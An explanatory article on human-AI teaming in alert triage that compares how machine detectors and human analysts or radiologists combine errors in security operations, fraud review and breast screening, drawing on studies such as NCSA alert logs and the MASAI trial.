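# Human–AI teaming in alert triage: how handoffs, workload and accountability affect which errors are caught

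## What alert triage is and how it goes wrong

An alert is a case that monitoring software has flagged as possibly harmful. Alert triage is deciding whether to close an alert, examine it further, or act on it. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) defines triage in computer security as deciding whether an alert is justified, and so worth investigating, or a false positive. Banks do similar work on card payments, and breast-screening programmes do it on X-ray images. In all of these settings, harmful cases are rare, and people with limited time check some or all of what the software has sorted. This division of labour is usually called human–AI teaming.

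In computer security, alert triage is the job of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's machines and networks for attacks. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC was two to ten people, and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual tiers. Tier 1 analysts do the first triage, tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 passes up, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and threat hunting, the search for intruders that no alert has flagged.

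### From event to outcome

Triage begins with an event, such as a network connection, a payment or a mammogram. Software scores the event or tests it against a rule, which amounts to a yes-or-no score. Events that score above a preset threshold become alerts and go to an analyst, while the rest usually pass without anyone looking at them. The analyst closes the alert, escalates it or acts on it. It may take minutes or months to learn whether the event was harmful, and sometimes no one ever finds out.

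A break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois in November 2021 shows the whole sequence. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed it from the SOC's alert logs and incident report in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The attacker got into a server through a database on which one username had no password, connecting at 03:42 and downloading files by 03:44. The break-in itself raised no alert. The first alert fired when the captured server crossed a threshold by scanning 250 outside machines within five seconds. By 07:11, when an analyst recognised what was happening and cut the server off, the incident had produced 1,101 alerts. An average machine on that network produced 0.14 in a four-hour window. About an hour later, outside vendors confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious. The same attacker had scanned the network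 on five days about a month earlier, but those scans raised only five alerts, too few to attract attention.

The software missed the first harmful step but caught a later one. Almost three and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first human action. An attacker who stayed inactive after getting into the server might have remained there much longer.

Fraud analysts have less time to decide. Suppose someone uses a card to buy electronics in a country where its owner has never shopped. A model scores the payment, and the bank holds it because the score is too high. An analyst reviews the account history, perhaps phones the customer, and releases the payment or blocks the card. If a fraudulent payment gets a low score, the bank doesn't hold it and may only learn of the fraud when the customer sees the payment on a statement and reports it.

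In breast screening, the event is a set of X-ray images from a woman who has no symptoms. Software may mark suspicious areas or score the images for the likelihood of cancer. A radiologist decides whether to call the woman back, and further imaging or a biopsy then determines whether she has cancer. If she has cancer and nobody calls her back, it may appear as a lump before her next appointment. Unlike in the other two settings, people have traditionally checked every case. A radiologist reads each examination, and in many European programmes two of them do. If software filtered the images, some cases would for the first time not be seen by any person.

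A threshold can also apply to several events together. In risk-based alerting, a method that dates from 2018, software adds up weaker signals and raises an alert for manual review only when several occur together, such as when three different detection rules fire for one user within a day.

A language model may also sit between the detector and the analyst, collecting the evidence on an alert and proposing a verdict. It is hard to say how many SOCs work this way. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a security vendor's account of the survey, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools of some kind and that 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The handoff is the point at which a case passes from machine to person, and it includes any verdict, score, reasons and evidence that go with the case. Automatic closure is when the machine closes a case as harmless and no person looks at it.

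### Two errors and how to count them

The machine and the analyst can each make two kinds of error. They can treat a harmless case as harmful, which is a false alarm (a false positive), or treat a harmful case as harmless, which is a missed harm (a false negative).

Security practitioners disagree about which alerts count as false. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools had high false-positive rates, but attributed most of those alarms to "benign triggers", where the alarm correctly detects an event that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a detection rule should fire on a company's own scheduled vulnerability scan because it looks like an attacker's scan. The scan is harmless, so acting on the alert in triage is still a false alarm, even though nothing is wrong with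 the rule.

The share of alerts that are correct can depend heavily on how "correct" is defined. Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million NCSA alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. Benign triggers made up 49% and failed attack attempts 27%, while another 24% had no clear explanation. Only 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%, belonged to attacks that succeeded. At least three-quarters of the alerts were correct if benign triggers and failed attempts count, but only about one in 13,000 was if the attack must have succeeded. The second figure counts alerts rather than attacks, and the database break-in described above produced 1,101 alerts, so it probably accounts for nearly all of the 1,114.

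Describing a triage system requires four rates. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that the system detects, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The interception rate is the share of the machine's errors that a person corrects before they take effect. It has to be stated separately for false alarms and missed harms because the two rates can differ greatly.

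If 100 of 10,000 events are harmful, the base rate is 1%. A detector with 90% recall that wrongly flags 5% of harmless events would catch 90 of the harmful events, miss 10, and flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The analyst's queue would then hold 585 alerts, of which 90 are real, so precision would be about 15%.

The detector sounds good but produces a poor queue because its 5% rate of wrong flags applies to 99 times as many events as its 90% detection rate. Ndichu and colleagues and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) both credit this argument to the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson, and both treat it as a limit that better rules alone will not remove. Precision falls quickly as harmful events become rarer. With 10 harmful events in 10,000 instead of 100, the same detector would produce 9 real alerts among roughly 509, a precision below 2%. To get back to 15%, it would have to cut its rate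 of wrong flags from 5% to about 0.5%.

Suppose an analyst then reads all 585 alerts and recognises 90% of the real ones, confirming 81 and closing the other 9 as harmless. Including the 10 that the detector missed, 19 harms get through. The analyst also correctly closes 450 of the 495 false alarms.

| | Detector alone | After an analyst reads every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events caught | 90 | 81 |
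| Missed harms | 10 | 19 |
| False alarms remaining | 495 | 45 |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |
| Precision | 15% | 64% |

The analyst intercepted 450 of the machine's 495 false alarms (91%) and none of its 10 missed harms. Neither interception rate includes the 9 harms that the machine classified correctly but the analyst missed, so an evaluation that reported only interception would leave them out.

The analyst's 90% is an assumption, and there is little evidence of how well working analysts perform. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases built from real alarms. The analysts' decisions were correct in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. The 83% is overall accuracy on six cases that included false alarms, so it does not measure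 the share of real attacks that analysts recognise.

### What reading an alert can undo

The zero in the example would be the same however skilled the analyst was. A perfect analyst would close all 495 false alarms and confirm all 90 real alerts, but would still miss the 10 harms that never entered the queue. A person can remove a false alarm by reading it, but can recover a harm that the machine missed only if the workflow shows that case to someone.

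There are ways to arrange that, such as a second detector or a sample of cases from below the threshold, but they take a lot of work. In the example, an analyst reads 6.5 alerts for every real one. The 9,415 events below the threshold include 10 harms, so an analyst searching them at random would read about 940 events for each harm found. A customer's complaint or a lump that a patient finds may also reveal a missed case, but only after the error has taken effect.

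The NCSA records contain real cases of this kind. Eleven attacks succeeded during the period the alert data covers, and Yang and colleagues found that network alerts could not have revealed four of them. Even an analyst who read that queue perfectly would have found at most seven. The SOC also had other sources of alerts and eventually learned of all eleven. The true share that network alerts could reveal may be lower than seven in eleven, because the total excludes any attacks that nobody discovered. Eleven attacks are also too few to give a reliable rate.

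Analysts can also miss the chance to catch a false alarm if an automatic system acts on it before anyone reads it. From 2020 the NCSA used an automatic router to block the addresses behind certain alerts in real time. It handled 6.5 million alerts, 45% of the total in the later period, without involving an analyst. The SOC had designed it to be conservative, yet by the paper's figures about 2.5 million of those alerts were benign triggers. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the router. Blocking a harmless scanner does little harm, but when a system wrongly declines a traveller's only bank card, a review the next morning is too late to prevent the harm.

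The example also assumes that someone opens every alert. During the data breach at the American retailer Target, alerts fired but the SOC did not heed them, so the result was the same as if there had been no alerts. Ndichu and colleagues measure this failure with the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision.

Lowering the threshold brings some of the missed harms into the queue, along with many more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Overloaded teams therefore have a reason to raise it. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs*, 57% of companies suppress detection rules to reduce their workload. *The Exclusion Ratchet* distinguishes triage, which deals with one alert at a time, from narrowing a rule, which permanently changes what the rule can detect. After a rule is narrowed, any real attack that only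 the old rule would have caught no longer produces an alert for an analyst to review.

### Why people do not read everything

If a person read every event, no harmful event would go unseen. This is possible in breast screening, where each event is a scheduled appointment, but a SOC has too many events. The nine-member NCSA team faced about 13,764 alerts a day even after automatic blocking, or about 1,500 per person if nobody ever took a day off. Before automatic blocking, the average was about 134,000 a day. To find what the detector missed, the team would also have to read the underlying connection logs, which are several orders of magnitude larger.

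The data come from a single SOC, which differs from a typical company's. Its network is partly open by design so that researchers anywhere can connect, and a wave of botnet scanning raised the early counts. But the data leave out alerts from individual machines and from commercial tools, so the true load was higher. Still, the count comes from logs, unlike most of the figures in circulation.

Many of those figures come from companies that sell security products. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites "a global study" for its figure of 4,484 alerts a day, of which teams ignore 67%. Activant Capital's *The Long Road to Automating the SOC*, an investor's paper, takes its similar figure of 4,500 from a 2023 report by Vectra, which sells threat-detection software. The number also appears in SANS Institute's *AI-Human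 Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which TandemTrace sponsored and which uses TandemTrace's platform as its example. That paper also says the SANS 2025 survey found that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Neither figure appears in Crowley's report of the survey, which the vendor Elastic sponsored.

Academic researchers cite vendors' reports too. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of SOCs in which alert volume helps to determine how much a language model saves. It cites reports from Palo Alto Networks, Vectra and Prophet Security, and a Ponemon Institute survey that another vendor, Crogl, commissioned. The vendors may well be right that SOCs leave a large share of alerts unread, but their surveys mostly record what respondents believe about their own queues. A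 SOC would get a better measure of its uninvestigated rate from its own logs.

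## How machine and human errors combine

A machine and an analyst checking the same case can both make mistakes. Their combined accuracy depends on the rule that turns their two verdicts into one decision and on how often they are wrong about the same cases.

### Two ways to combine verdicts

An ordinary alert queue treats a case as harmful only if the detector flags it and the analyst confirms it. If the two err independently, their combined recall is the product of their individual recalls, so a detector and an analyst with 90% recall each will together catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harms. The rule is attractive because false alarm rates multiply too, which leaves fewer false alarms. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless events and the analyst wrongly confirmed one in 11 of those, so only about 0.45% of harmless events ended as false alarms.

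Alternatively, the pair can act when either checker says a case is harmful. A harm then gets through only if both miss it, so the miss rates multiply: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a recall of 99%. This also causes more false alarms, because both checkers must clear a harmless event to avoid one. With the same error rates, the pair would wrongly act on 1 − (0.95 × 0.91), or almost 14%, of harmless events.

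For 10,000 events of which 100 are harmful, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Events the analyst reads | Harms caught | Missed harms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Both must say harmful | 585 | 81 | 19 | 45 | 64% |
| Either is enough | 9,415 | 99 | 1 | 1,350 | 7% |

The last row assumes that the analyst is as accurate on events the detector didn't flag as on those it did. It also requires the analyst to read every event below the threshold, which a SOC can't do.

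Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram mixes the two rules. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled its intended use. The radiologist examines a spot if either the radiologist or the software notices it, but the radiologist alone decides whether it looks like cancer. If each independently overlooks 10% of cancers, and the radiologist also dismisses 10% of those noticed, the software reduces the share of cancers missed from 19% to about 11%. The share overlooked falls from 10% to 1%. Nearly all of the remaining misses are cancers that the radiologist looked at and dismissed, so better marking would not recover them.

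Real readings show a similar trade-off. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers were found only after screening had cleared them. With software marks to look at, the radiologists recognised the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also called back 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

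### When both miss the same cases

Two checkers who each miss 10% of harms jointly miss 1% only if their errors are independent. If the person still misses 10% overall but misses half of the harms that the machine missed, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, five times as much. If the person misses everything that the machine misses, the pair misses 10%, the same as the machine alone.

Strigini and colleagues write the general case as

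joint missed share = (machine's missed share × person's missed share) + covariance.

The covariance measures how much the two checkers' chances of failing rise and fall together from case to case. It is zero for independent checkers, and in the example it is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. It can be negative if the person is especially good at the cases the machine tends to get wrong.

Overlapping misses lower recall when either verdict is enough to flag a case. When both must agree, overlap raises recall slightly, because only one harm goes undetected when the human and the machine miss the same case. In the example, recall would be 85% instead of 81%. Overlapping false alarms are the problem for an alert queue. If a new analyst also mistakes the company's own vulnerability scan for an attack, the analyst's review won't remove the false alarm.

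Two checkers can miss the same harms even if they never see each other's work, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 80% of harms are easy and each checker misses 2% of them, while 20% are hard and each misses 42%. Each checker then misses 10% of harms overall, so if difficulty played no part, both would miss the same harm about 1% of the time. Instead, both miss about 3.6% of harms, even though their errors are independent on any given case, because each checker's misses are concentrated among the hard cases.

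This affects which improvements to the machine are worth making. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers that they consider realistic. The software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones, nine in ten cancers are easy, and the radiologist using the software misses 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth would lower its overall miss rate from 10.4% to 4.7%, but the radiologist's would fall only to 18.7%, because the radiologist would have found most of those cancers anyway. The same reduction on difficult cancers would lower the software's miss rate less, to 6.7%, but the radiologist's more, to 17.1%. A buyer who compared the two versions only on the software's own accuracy would therefore choose the one that helps the radiologist less. Even with perfect software, the radiologist would still miss 16.6% of cancers unless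 the radiologist's own skills or habits changed.

The 2003 comparison gives some idea of how much software can struggle with the same cancers that human readers find hard. When reviewers looked back at the earlier films, they judged that the original reader should have caught 11 of the cancers, and the software marked 10 of those. It marked five of the 20 that had apparently shown only minimal signs.

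Errors also coincide when the machine's verdict influences the person. Automation bias, giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, can lead a person to miss what the machine missed. Shared errors look the same in an ordinary evaluation whatever their cause, so identifying this influence requires people to review the same cases with and without the machine's output.

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The researchers deliberately included 20 cancers that the computer-aided detection (CAD) software had missed, either by marking the wrong place or by marking nothing. Twenty British screening professionals read the films with the software's output, but were told to look at the films first. They did unexpectedly badly, so the researchers gave the same films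 to 19 others without the output.

| Cancers, by what the software did | Correct decisions without its output | Correct decisions with its output |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 46% | 21% |

The readers in the middle column never saw the software's marks, yet they did much worse on the cancers it had missed, which shows that those cancers were harder for people as well as for the software. The drop from 46% to 21% in the bottom row suggests that the software also influenced readers, perhaps because they took the absence of marks as reassurance. After consulting senior readers, the researchers excluded six cancers as probably invisible on the films, which changed the bottom row to 54% and 33%.

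The 25-point drop probably overstates the software's influence. The researchers couldn't randomly assign readers to the two groups, and the group that saw the software's output also did nine points worse on cancers the software had marked correctly, although that difference was not statistically significant. That group may have been less willing to call women back, which would account for some of the drop. Subtracting the nine points leaves a drop of about 16. The software also missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about 30% in the larger trial before it. In that trial, the marks made no significant difference to readers' average recall.

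The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiding the machine's verdict until the analyst has decided would reduce its influence but would not help with cases that are hard for both, which need a second checker with different evidence. *Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* reports an experiment that varied how much information a person and an automated alarm shared. The more they shared, the worse the pair became at telling normal states from abnormal ones, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. A language model that summarises the same logs the analyst is about to read may save time, but on this evidence it is a weaker second check than a detector with its own source of data.

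### How likely harm must be before acting

Which errors to accept depends on what they cost. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed harm. Acting on the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and closing it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Acting is cheaper when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a case is worth acting on when the chance of harm exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. An analyst who closes cases that are "probably fine" is then using far too high a threshold, and would close a case with a 5% chance of harm.

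The running example shows how demanding this is. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each missed harm as 50, acting on all 585 alerts without reading them gives an error total of 495 + (10 × 50) = 995. Having the analyst read them all gives 45 + (19 × 50), which is also 995. The analyst closes 459 alerts, of which 450 are false alarms and nine (2%) are harmful, so at 50 to one the benefit and harm cancel exactly, not counting the analyst's pay. Having the analyst read the alerts reduces the error total if a miss counts as less than 50 false alarms, and increases it if a miss counts as more.

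A detector usually produces a score rather than a probability, so deciding which events to flag also requires the base rate. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) gives the standard rule, which is to flag an event when its score is sufficiently more common among harmful events than among harmless ones. If missing a harmful event is treated as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the score has to be about twice as common among harmful events at a base rate of 1%, and about 20 times as common at a base rate of 0.1%.

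All this assumes one probability per case, but a handoff involves two, the machine's and the analyst's, and merging them can count the same evidence twice. For example, an analyst reviewing an alert with a 15% chance of being real notices that the login came from a familiar device. Familiar devices are five times as common in harmless cases as in harmful ones, so the probability falls to 3.4%, still above the 2% threshold. If the machine has labelled the alert "probably benign" because of the same device, an analyst who treats the label as separate evidence divides the odds by five again, arrives at 0.7%, and closes the case.

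*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of double counting in a theoretical model. When the person and the machine draw on mostly different evidence, the machine's advice helps even a person who double-counts. When their evidence overlaps moderately, advice from a weak machine makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable machine makes up for the double counting. When the overlap is heavy, it is always best for either the person or the machine to decide alone.

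Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining checkers' probabilities will, in some settings, be less accurate than the weaker checker alone, unless it in effect always follows the same checker. This covers averaging, majority voting and following whichever checker is more confident. The proof assumes that each checker's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of the cases it rates at 30%, 30% really are harmful.

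The reason is again the overlap between the machine's errors and the analyst's doubts. Suppose a calibrated machine rates 100 cases as 95% likely to be attacks, and five of them are harmless. If the analyst doubts five of the 100, those could be the five harmless ones or five real attacks, and calibration alone doesn't show which.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and it gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, although they do not matter equally in triage. A SOC can also avoid the theorem's limit by learning how the two checkers' errors relate, but this requires records of both verdicts and the true outcome for the same cases. The theorem allows one simple arrangement without such data, in which one checker decides and the other overrides only when certain. For example, an analyst who knows that the company's own scanner set off an alert can safely close it whatever the machine's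 score.

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) is the classical analysis of alarms paired with human operators in cockpits, power-plant control rooms and automated factories. It treats the alarm and the operator as two detectors with partly correlated, noisy inputs. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods show that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and operator together, and that the best one depends on the operator's workload.

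It is less clear whether to raise or lower the alarm's threshold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) summarises the 1985 analysis as showing that a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments with student pilots gave some support to the opposite choice, because an alarm that produced four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy. But about half of the events in those experiments were real conflicts between aircraft. Harmful events are far rarer in a SOC, so an alarm set to catch as large a share of them would produce many more false alarms for each harmful event it caught.

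### Whether more review catches more harm

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a SOC in which three detectors look for attacks and an event is flagged if any one of them raises an alert. Each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless events, so together they flag 14.3%, and their combined recall is 98.4%. An analyst then reads a random share of the alerts, recognises 90% of the real attacks among them and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. As that share rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but recall also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. They conclude that reviewing every alert is not best for detection and that SOCs should look for an optimal intermediate share.

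The parameters are invented, and according to the paper, the model has yet to be tested against real incidents. The recall result depends mainly on the assumption that the system acts on every unread alert. The system then stops every attack whose alert goes unread, while an analyst who reads the alert stops the attack only 90% of the time, so reading can only lower recall. If the SOC instead drops unread alerts, the same equations give the opposite result.

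| Share of alerts read | Recall, unread alerts acted on | False-alarm rate, unread alerts acted on | Recall, unread alerts dropped | False-alarm rate, unread alerts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Between these extremes, reading more alerts raises recall whenever an unread attack has less than a 90% chance of being stopped. The paper partly acknowledges this, noting that the balance shifts back towards human review if automatic responses sometimes fail. Its assumption roughly fits a bank that automatically holds every high-scoring payment. A SOC with a backlog that nobody opens is close to the opposite extreme, so reducing review there based on the model would be a serious mistake.

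Even on the paper's own assumption, the best choice is to read either all the alerts or none, for any fixed weighting of the two errors and leaving aside the effort of reading. Recall and the false-alarm rate both change linearly with the share of alerts read, so each further alert read lowers recall by the same amount and removes the same number of false alarms. In 10,000 events at the paper's base rate of 2%, going from no review to full review adds about 20 missed attacks and removes about 1,330 false alarms. Errors therefore do less total harm under full review unless one missed attack is worse than about 67 false alarms.

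How much that ratio matters depends heavily on what the system does when it acts on an alert. At 12% review, the simulated system would act on about 1,400 unread alerts in those 10,000 events, about 1,230 of them harmless. Quarantining 1,230 harmless files would be a nuisance, but the paper recommends its model for industrial sites such as oil and gas plants, where a wrong automatic action could halt production.

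Choosing at random which alerts the analyst reads is a further simplification. Aljumaily and colleagues expect that reading the highest-scoring alerts first would generally improve on their results. But they assume that the system acts on unread alerts, so this order would make the results worse. The analyst would spend the time on mostly real alerts and wrongly close a tenth of the real ones, while the system acted on the likely false alarms. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first makes sense when unread alerts are dropped, but when the system acts on them, the analyst should start with the alerts most likely to be false.

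## Sorting alerts into levels of review

Reordering cases for review helps only if some would otherwise go unread or if waiting does harm. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, report a randomised trial in which software reordered the reading list for chest X-rays from UK primary care. The reordering had no significant effect on the lung cancer pathway, and they advise against using it in that setting.

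A score can also determine how many people, if any, read a case. A review tier is the level of human checking a case gets based on its score. Tiers shift reading time from cases that are almost certainly harmless to cases where another look may find something.

### What each cut-off trades

The software scores cases, and cut-offs divide the scores into tiers. A full set of tiers has three cut-offs. The software automatically closes cases that score below the lowest. One person reads cases between the lowest and middle cut-offs, and two people read cases between the middle and highest. Cases above the highest are escalated even if a reader would have cleared them. Cases that the software fails to score need a default tier, normally full review.

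A Swedish breast-screening trial shows how much the bands can differ. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) used software to score each examination from 1 to 10 and counted the cancers radiologists found in each band.

| Score | Examinations | Radiologists reading each | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
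|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Closing examinations scored 1 to 7 without a reading would have saved 30,464 readings and missed the six cancers that radiologists found among them. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists read for about 100 hours for each of those cancers, compared with just over four hours for each cancer in the 8–9 band. Raising the cut-off from 7 to 9 would save about a fifth more readings, but the additional cancers missed would be five times the original six.

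In general, a case is worth reading when

p × q × c_FN > r,

where p and c_FN are the probability of harm and the cost of a missed harm, as before, q is the chance that the reader would recognise the harm, and r is the cost of one reading. This leaves out the false alarms that a reader may add. For scores 1 to 7, p × q was about one in 5,100. But that is an average over the band, and cancers probably become more common as the score rises, so the cases just below the cut-off are riskier to close than the average suggests.

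A lower cut-off closes fewer cases and misses fewer cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, a review, describes a study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which a low cut-off reduced workload by 17% and excluded 1% of examinations that showed cancer.

Automatic closure also discards information that a reader would have had and the software lacked. Of the 440 women whom the Swedish radiologists called back despite scores of 1 to 9, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump, which did not affect the scores because the software assessed only the images. A programme that closed low-scoring examinations unread would need another way to act on reported symptoms, just as a SOC would need a way for an employee's report of odd behaviour to override a low score.

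Setting a higher cut-off for a second reading saves the second reader's time but leaves more of the harms that the first reader misses undetected. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. Second readings find far more cancers per examination where cancers are concentrated. If a single radiologist would have overlooked one in ten of the 208 cancers in the top band, a second reading there would find one missed cancer for about every 140 examinations.

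The cut-off for escalation protects against a different error, a reader dismissing a harm that the software has correctly flagged. The Swedish team told radiologists to call back women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists called back 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those called back had cancer. Calling back all 490 automatically could have found any cancers the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but it would have added 301 women to the 861 called back in that half of the trial, an increase of 35%. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, took a middle course. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that examinations above a set score went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither original reader had picked them out.

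Cut-offs also need adjusting to local cases. The software's maker had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7% of the Swedish examinations scored 10. This is harder for a SOC because its alerts can change within hours. If it sends every alert above a fixed score to two analysts, a surge in scanning can give them more alerts than they can handle. If it sends the top 5% instead, the workload stays in proportion to the number of alerts, but during an attack some alerts that would normally go to two analysts will go to only one.

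### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

The final results of the Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). No other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any by then, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

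Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. The hospital's image archive assigned each woman after the radiographer took her images, so neither of them knew the woman's group. The 16 radiologists did know, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

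In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The second radiologist could see the first's assessment, as is normal in that region, so the two readings were not independent. Radiologists saw the score for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first without software marks and then with marks on suspicious areas. The software never analysed the control group's images.

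The researchers feared that single reading would miss cancers, and were prepared to halt the trial if detection fell to 3 per 1,000 women. After the first 80,033 women, detection was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. Radiologists had made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Over the whole trial, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group.

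Finding more cancers does not prove that fewer were missed, so the main outcome was interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group (roughly 93).

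The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the saving in work. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below 1.2, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse by more than the agreed margin. It was not significantly better (p = 0.41). Both Allegretto and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describe the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

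Recall was statistically significantly higher in the AI group than in the control group (80.5% vs. 73.8%, p = 0.031), while specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. Recall improved across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

The counts behind the recall figures, reported by ecancer, make the improvement harder to interpret. Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found by screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if it had matched the control group's 93 interval cancers, its recall would have been higher than the control group's, at 78.4%, because every extra cancer found counts as a harm caught.

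Some of those extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, so finding them early may have helped the women. Others might never have caused illness. Lång and colleagues raised this concern after the first 80,000 women, when the AI group had 60 in-situ cancers and the control group 38. Chance may also explain part of the difference. But the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 versus 48), comparisons that Gommers and colleagues present as descriptive only. The next screening round should help clarify whether the extra cancers were found early, since early detection should leave fewer to find then.

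The trial tested tiering and image marking together, so their effects cannot be separated. Radiologists also saw the risk score, because Lång and colleagues hoped that a low score would make them less likely to raise false alarms and a high score would make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. The extra detections might have come from the marks, from the scores, or from readers having more attention to spare for the top band. The 44% reduction in reading workload came from single reading, but a SOC that copied only the tiers could not assume it would also get the higher recall.

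The results also don't establish that one radiologist finds as much as two do in the low band. Nobody had scored the control group's images, so there was no matching set of low-scoring examinations read by two radiologists. Lång told Allegretto that her team is now running the same software on those images to make that comparison.

MASAI tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine, and radiologists at a single centre, most of them experienced, read all the images. Observational studies in other countries also found higher detection with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while reading fell by a third, and that a German study of 463,094 women found a rate of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Because these studies did not use random assignment, some of the differences may reflect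 which women or radiologists were in each group.

### Leaving low-risk images unread: the AITIC trial

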